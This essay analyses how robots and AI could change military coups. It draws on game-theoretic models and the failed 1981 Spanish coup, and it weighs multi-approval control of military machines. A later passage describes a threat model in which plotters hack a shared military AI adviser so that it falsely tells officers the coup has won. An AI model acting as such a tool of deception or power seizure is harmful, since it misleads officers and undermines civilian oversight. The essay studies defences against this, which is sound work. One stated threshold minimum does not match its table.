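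Refusing to work is another form of resistance, and strikers don't have to face a robot. If a country needs 70% of its normal output to keep going and people do all the work, a strike by more than 30% of them brings it to a halt. If machines can supply 20% of normal output, more than half the workers have to strike, and if machines can supply 50%, more than 80% do. A strike becomes useless, the outcome Forethought fears, only when machines can supply the full 70%. The success of a real strike depends more on who stops work than on how many do, since a few hundred power engineers matter more than thousands of shop assistants.

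Forethought adds that governments might come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of citizens. It compares this with countries rich in natural resources, whose governments often become less accountable because they can raise money without taxing the public. Such rulers could wait out a strike for longer, even if their machines could not yet do the strikers' jobs.

### When a show of force looks like fear

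Filling the streets with robots might also make plotters look weak. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, models a ruler who knows how strong his regime is and can spend resources to make rebellion harder on those who join, for example by strengthening his security forces. Citizens see what he does and have imprecise private information about the regime's strength. Suppose a citizen who joins a rebellion loses f by taking part and gains 1 if the regime falls. If citizens infer nothing from the ruler's choice, the regime falls when its strength is at most 1 − f, so raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1.

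Citizens can learn more by considering why the ruler made a show of force. In Lukyanov's formula, raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the ruler's payoff by 0.08. If citizens' private information can be off by up to 0.25 in either direction, there is an equilibrium in which only rulers with a strength between 0.08 and 0.5 make a show of force. For weaker rulers, staying in power isn't worth that loss, and stronger ones expect so few people to rebel that they don't need a show of force. Citizens who see one can therefore rule out both the weakest rulers and the strongest, which makes it both good and bad news about the regime.

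In this equilibrium the good news is enough to prevent a rebellion. Citizens know that the ruler would not have paid for the display unless he meant to hold on, so nobody attacks. A ruler with a strength of 0.3 survives, although he would have fallen without the display. In discussing the model, however, Lukyanov stresses the bad news, that heavy security can act as a "signal of fear" and invite a larger attack when the regime is only moderately strong. He cites Lorentzen's work on authoritarian states, where extra security sometimes exposes a leader's vulnerability. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow from the equilibrium, in which a show of force always stops the attack.

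Lukyanov's ruler is defending a government, while plotters start out attacking one. Once plotters hold the capital, their position against a crowd is much the same as the ruler's. Their position with the army is less similar, because they may still need officers to join them.

Robots would change what people infer from the display in two ways. First, they may be cheaper to deploy than soldiers. If the display cost the ruler 0.04 instead of 0.08, regimes with a strength as low as 0.04 could use it, so citizens would learn less from it about his strength. Second, civilians, like officers, may notice that the soldiers are missing and infer that the plotters fear their own troops.

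Confident plotters might therefore keep most of their robots out of sight. In Lukyanov's model, strong rulers who make no show of force can benefit when weaker rulers make a bigger show, because citizens then attack the restrained rulers less. This happens only if citizens' private information is poor enough. In the example, errors larger than 0.5 would have to be possible. Hiding the robots is risky for plotters, because people would also see empty streets if the coup had collapsed.

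### When would people resist?

Officers are most likely to hold back when the plotters have enough robots to frighten their allies but too few to do without those allies. The game can show this if the chance that the plotters discard an officer rises with r. If that chance is twice r, capped at 100%, and the other payoffs stay as before, the reward b is 1 − 3r until r reaches 0.5. No officer joins once b is zero or less.

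| Robotic force r | Chance that an officer is discarded | Threshold for success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.70 |

The threshold is lowest, at 0.33, when robots make up a third of the force. Plotters with fewer robots still need their officers and can make believable promises to them, while plotters with many more can win without officers. Where the low point falls depends on invented numbers, but it will exist whenever officers' fear of being discarded grows faster than the robots' usefulness.

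In that middle range, whether officers go on to fight depends largely on the government. If a respected commander announces early that he will defend it, other officers learn that they would not be fighting alone. Officers who refuse to join the coup may wait if the president is already a prisoner and nobody speaks for him. They are also more likely to submit if the plotters punish only those who don't cooperate, even when the officers know that few of their colleagues back the coup.

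Civilians are more likely to resist when they value the government under attack, when they can still appeal to some soldiers on the streets, and when the economy cannot run without civilian labor. They are more likely to submit if the machines can disperse a crowd quickly and nobody in the army seems to object.

Officers' and civilians' choices also affect each other. In Casper and Tyson's model, a large protest is a public signal to officers. Robots that cleared the streets within an hour would remove that signal before most officers had seen it. Civilians would then have to wait for a sign of opposition from the army before they tried again, while officers waited for a sign that the public would back them. A strike could break this deadlock, because officers would notice the power going out even if nobody was in the square.

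## What stops a small group from passing itself off as the whole army?

A small faction benefits when officers and civilians each wait for the other to act, because it only needs most of the army to stay put. But a loyal majority can defeat the faction if the majority's size is common knowledge, so loyal commanders need to reach each other quickly and trust what they hear.

In the ten-brigade army, suppose all eight uncommitted commanders are loyal but none of them knows about the others. A battalion commander, too junior to affect the result, thinks each of the eight is as likely to join the coup as to stay loyal. The plotters need four of them, so he puts the coup's chance of success at 64%, just above the 60% at which he joins. If one of the eight convinces him by telephone of his own loyalty, the battalion commander lowers his estimate to 50% and stays loyal too. Similar calls with two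 others lower it to 19%.

Private calls spread the news slowly, since eight commanders would need 28 calls for every pair to speak. Someone they all trust can spread it faster.

### Spain, 23 February 1981

In Spain that person was King Juan Carlos, whom the dictator Francisco Franco had named as his successor and who commanded the armed forces as head of state. The plotters needed him too. All three leading plotters claimed to speak for him, according to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026), though nobody has proved that he approved of the coup.

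Charles Powell's *The 1981 coup d'état and trial in Spain* (2019) describes how the false claim spread. General Alfonso Armada, the former head of the king's household, told Jaime Milans del Bosch that the king was fed up with the prime minister. Milans was a devoted monarchist and, as captain-general of Valencia, one of the generals who ran Spain's military regions.

At 6:23 p.m. Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero arrived at parliament with about 320 civil guards. The police on duty thought it was an anti-terrorist operation and let him in. Shouting "in the name of the King", he took the government and all 350 deputies hostage. At 6:45 Milans declared a state of emergency in Valencia and sent out tanks, announcing that he would keep order until the king gave him instructions.

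The plotters had expected the Brunete Armoured Division, the army's best-equipped unit, to occupy Madrid. Its commander, General Juste, doubted their assurance that the king supported them. He called the palace, asked for Armada, and learned that he was neither there nor expected. The units preparing to advance on Madrid stood down, although some of the division's troops held the television headquarters until after 9 p.m. Juste's call also alerted the palace to Armada's part in the plot.

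The king spent the evening telephoning the captains-general. Powell says they always offered their obedience once the king told them he did not support the coup. The plotters were holding the cabinet hostage, so the king also had the ministries' second-ranking officials form a provisional government, which gave the country a civilian authority that the plotters had not captured.

Muñoz Bolaños writes in *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F* that the king and the joint chiefs of staff tried to keep army units in their barracks because troops in the streets would have symbolised a successful coup.

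### What the generals thought of each other

Muñoz Bolaños, a Spanish historian, thinks the captains-general, the army's eleven regional commanders, were less obedient than Powell's account suggests. He argues that the coup failed because they were divided, and that those who wanted to join held back to avoid fighting their comrades, as had happened in the civil war that began in 1936. His best evidence is a note that Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the captain-general of Madrid, wrote that evening about where the eleven stood on the coup.

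Quintana counted three commanders, including himself, as firmly loyal, and Milans as already in revolt. He was less sure of the other seven. He thought the commander in Barcelona was law-abiding at heart but would join the revolt if the commander in Zaragoza did. The commander of the eighth region would follow the commander of the sixth, who was loyal. The commander of the second region was waiting for others to join first, and the one in the Balearic Islands was waiting to see what happened and would side with Milans.

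These are one man's guesses about his colleagues, but he wrote them down before anyone knew who would win, which is rare in the study of coups. They also closely resemble the coordination game. By Quintana's account, Barcelona would have followed if Zaragoza had risen. Together with Valencia, the Balearics and the second region, that could have given the plotters five of the eleven commands.

Zaragoza came close to rising. Its captain-general, Antonio Elícegui, testified that the king called him at about 8 p.m., warned him that people were falsely using the king's name, and asked him to check any doubtful order with the king before obeying it. Elícegui is not a reliable witness, since he also described a later call from the king over a military line that the palace did not have. Shortly after 9 p.m., units of the Brunete division that were on exercise nearby left their quarters despite an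 order confining troops to barracks. They returned at about 9:30. Muñoz Bolaños suggests that this was perhaps because no captain-general outside Valencia had sent out troops.

Powell's and Muñoz Bolaños's explanations can be reconciled. The king's calls probably did not convert the generals who sympathised with the coup, but they gave the loyal generals a clear position, which left the sympathisers with no consensus to join. The loyal generals did not necessarily care about democracy. Quintana later said he would have stormed parliament if the king had ordered it.

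### What the broadcast added

The king's televised address aired at 1:15 a.m., according to Powell, or at 1:45, according to Ara's *February 23*. A television crew had reached the palace only at 11:35 p.m. By the time the address aired, the Brunete division had stood down and the king had spoken to most of the captains-general. The plotters had also quarreled. Armada had entered parliament at about 12:30 a.m. to propose himself as head of a coalition government that would include Socialists and Communists. Tejero was outraged and threw him out. Powell thinks this quarrel doomed the coup.

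The address therefore came too late to decide what most of the senior generals did. Its main effect was probably to create common knowledge, because a captain-general who had heard from the king by telephone could not be sure what his colonels knew or what the king had told the others. Milans held out a little longer, until he received a telex from the king, who said that the coup was against the Crown and that he would neither abdicate nor leave Spain. Elícegui testified that Milans had withdrawn his troops by 4:30 a.m.

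The plotters also failed to control the news. Ara reports that the radio network Cadena SER kept broadcasting sound from inside parliament after the plotters ordered the microphones muted, so the public could follow events for hours before the king appeared.

In February 2026 the Spanish government released 153 documents about the failed 1981 coup (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years*, 2026). Junquera and Amat report in *Los archivos secretos del 23-F avalan el papel de Juan Carlos I* (2026) that the files confirm the king's fundamental role in the coup's failure. In one file, the conspirators call leaving the king free a key error (Spain in English, *Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos*, 2026). This fits Matthews's finding that coups rarely succeed when plotters fail to capture the leader. According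 to Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026), the files leave the main mysteries unsolved, including questions about the government Armada meant to form.

### If anyone can fake a general

Armada and Tejero misused the king's name without any special technology, and Juste exposed them with one telephone call. The Turkish plotters of 2016 claimed the authority of the chief of staff while holding him prisoner. Software that imitates faces and voices could make such claims more convincing, but it would also give officers a reason to doubt genuine ones. Its effect on a coup can only be inferred.

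Suppose an officer who is 20% sure that a coup has broad support sees a video of a general from another service endorsing it. If the general had an 80% chance of endorsing a coup with broad support and a 20% chance of endorsing one with narrow support, the officer's belief rises to 50%. But if plotters who fail to win the general over fake the video half the time, it appears in 90% of broad coups and 60% of narrow ones, and his belief rises only to 27%. If they always fake it, the video appears in every coup and his belief stays at 20%.

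Loyalists' denials become less convincing in the same way. Suppose an officer thinks the king is equally likely to support or oppose the coup, and that a king who opposed it would certainly say so on television. If nobody can fake the address, an officer who sees it can be sure the king opposes the coup. If loyalists would fake it half the time when the king supported the coup, the officer can be only 67% sure.

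When nobody believes anything on a screen, officers keep their initial beliefs. This usually hurts plotters, who need to persuade a doubtful army that they have already won. But if a faction's machines already hold the capital and can keep it as long as the army stays passive, the loyalists need to change officers' minds instead. A large number of fakes could then help the faction even if nobody believed them.

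Forethought imagines that most of the military relies on one AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack this system, rather than a broadcast, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Each officer would receive the message privately but know that his colleagues use the same system, so the message would work much like a public signal. If officers used several independent advisers, the plotters would have to compromise more than one.

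### What authenticated channels can prove

An authenticated channel lets a commander confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The king reportedly told Elícegui to check doubtful orders with him, which was a simple version of this. An officer is safer calling back on a number he already trusts than judging the voice on an incoming call, because a forger would have to control the line as well as imitate the voice.

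Authentication shows who is speaking, but not whether he is speaking freely. A captured general can be forced to speak, and he may know the real codes. Plotters may also include people who run the secure channels. The Spanish files implicate six members of the intelligence service in the 1981 plot, according to Spain in English. Confirmation from several commanders in different places would be harder to fake or coerce.

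A joint call in which all eight commanders confirmed their loyalty would help further, because it would make their loyalty common knowledge, which private calls cannot do no matter how secure they are.

Such a channel, if it reliably showed which side each officer supported, would expose a small group that claimed to speak for the army, but it would also help officers overthrow a government that most of them opposed. Milans himself used the army's command telephone network to seek support from other captains-general.

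### Making robots evidence of consent

Forethought recommends that military AI come from several suppliers, that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup, and that AI systems follow the law, which includes refusing to take part in a coup. To divide control, it suggests that orders pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judicial veto.

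Dividing control of the robots, as in the earlier example where three commanders must all approve, is meant to prevent coups. It would also make robots in the streets evidence that all the commanders had consented. Onlookers would have to know about the rule and believe that it still worked, so a secret rule might stop a coup but could not serve as a signal.

Suppose each official has an 80% chance of approving a deployment if the coup has broad support and a 20% chance if its support is narrow. Suppose also that in a real emergency each has a 95% chance of being available and approving. The officer again starts at 20%.

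| Approvals needed | Chance that a real emergency order goes through | Belief in broad support when the machines appear |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 95% | 50% |
| Any two of three | 99% | 68% |
| All three | 86% | 94% |

Requiring approval from any two of three officials makes an emergency order more likely to go through than relying on one official, and also makes the robots better evidence of support. Requiring all three makes that evidence much stronger but blocks about one genuine order in seven.

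The presence of robots from several manufacturers is weaker evidence of broad military support than it looks, because one group could control them all. Forethought warns that AI from a single project might design most military systems, in which case a few shared flaws could let an attacker take over the majority of them.

Forethought acknowledges that a rule requiring machines to follow the law has a difficulty, because the two sides may make contradictory claims about what the law requires. Soldiers face the same problem. In 1978 Spain adopted a rule that no soldier had to obey an order that was a crime against the constitution, but Milans still got his tanks onto the streets of Valencia. A law-following robot outside parliament might show only that somebody had given it a plausible legal argument.

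### Delay, collusion and repeal

Several approvals take longer than one, and in war a delay could be dangerous. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US military argues in its revised targeting doctrine that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A government could require several approvals only for large deployments inside the country, where a few minutes usually matter less. That would work only if plotters could not send the machines to the border and then order them back to the capital under wartime rules.

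Officials may also collude. If the officer thinks there is an even chance that one person appointed all three approvers and that they decide together, seeing the robots raises his belief to 61% instead of 94%. Choosing approvers from different services or including a judge would make collusion harder, and so would having different people appoint them.

The most serious objection is that a leader who wants to seize power can first abolish the rules. Forethought accepts this but argues that a government cannot change its suppliers' terms of service on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. It adds that some leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Rules that slow down ordinary work are easier to abolish, because a leader can cite efficiency.

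Openly abolishing the rules would also warn the army, since officers would know that robots in the streets no longer showed that anyone but the leader had consented. A secret bypass is more dangerous because onlookers would still take the robots as evidence of wider consent, even though nobody else had agreed.

### What American policy requires

American policy focuses mainly on whether a human exercises judgement over a weapon, and much less on how many humans must agree before it moves. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not clearly define them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would add detail by requiring that operators be able to supervise the systems, intervene and take manual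 control, and that the systems keep records of how they selected targets. Machines commanded by one general alone could meet all of these requirements.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor them, but the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the same Bloomberg report.

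The Pentagon also plans to put autonomous systems under one organisation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In his memorandum, he called for a path to the command by 1 October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The command was still a proposal in December, when an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

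How far this would concentrate control is unclear. Regional commanders would choose their own mix of systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This could spread the machines across several commands and suppliers. The National Law Review notes that the president could create the command under existing law if he notified Congress within 60 days, and that the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. Confirmation would not give senators a say in the commander's later orders.
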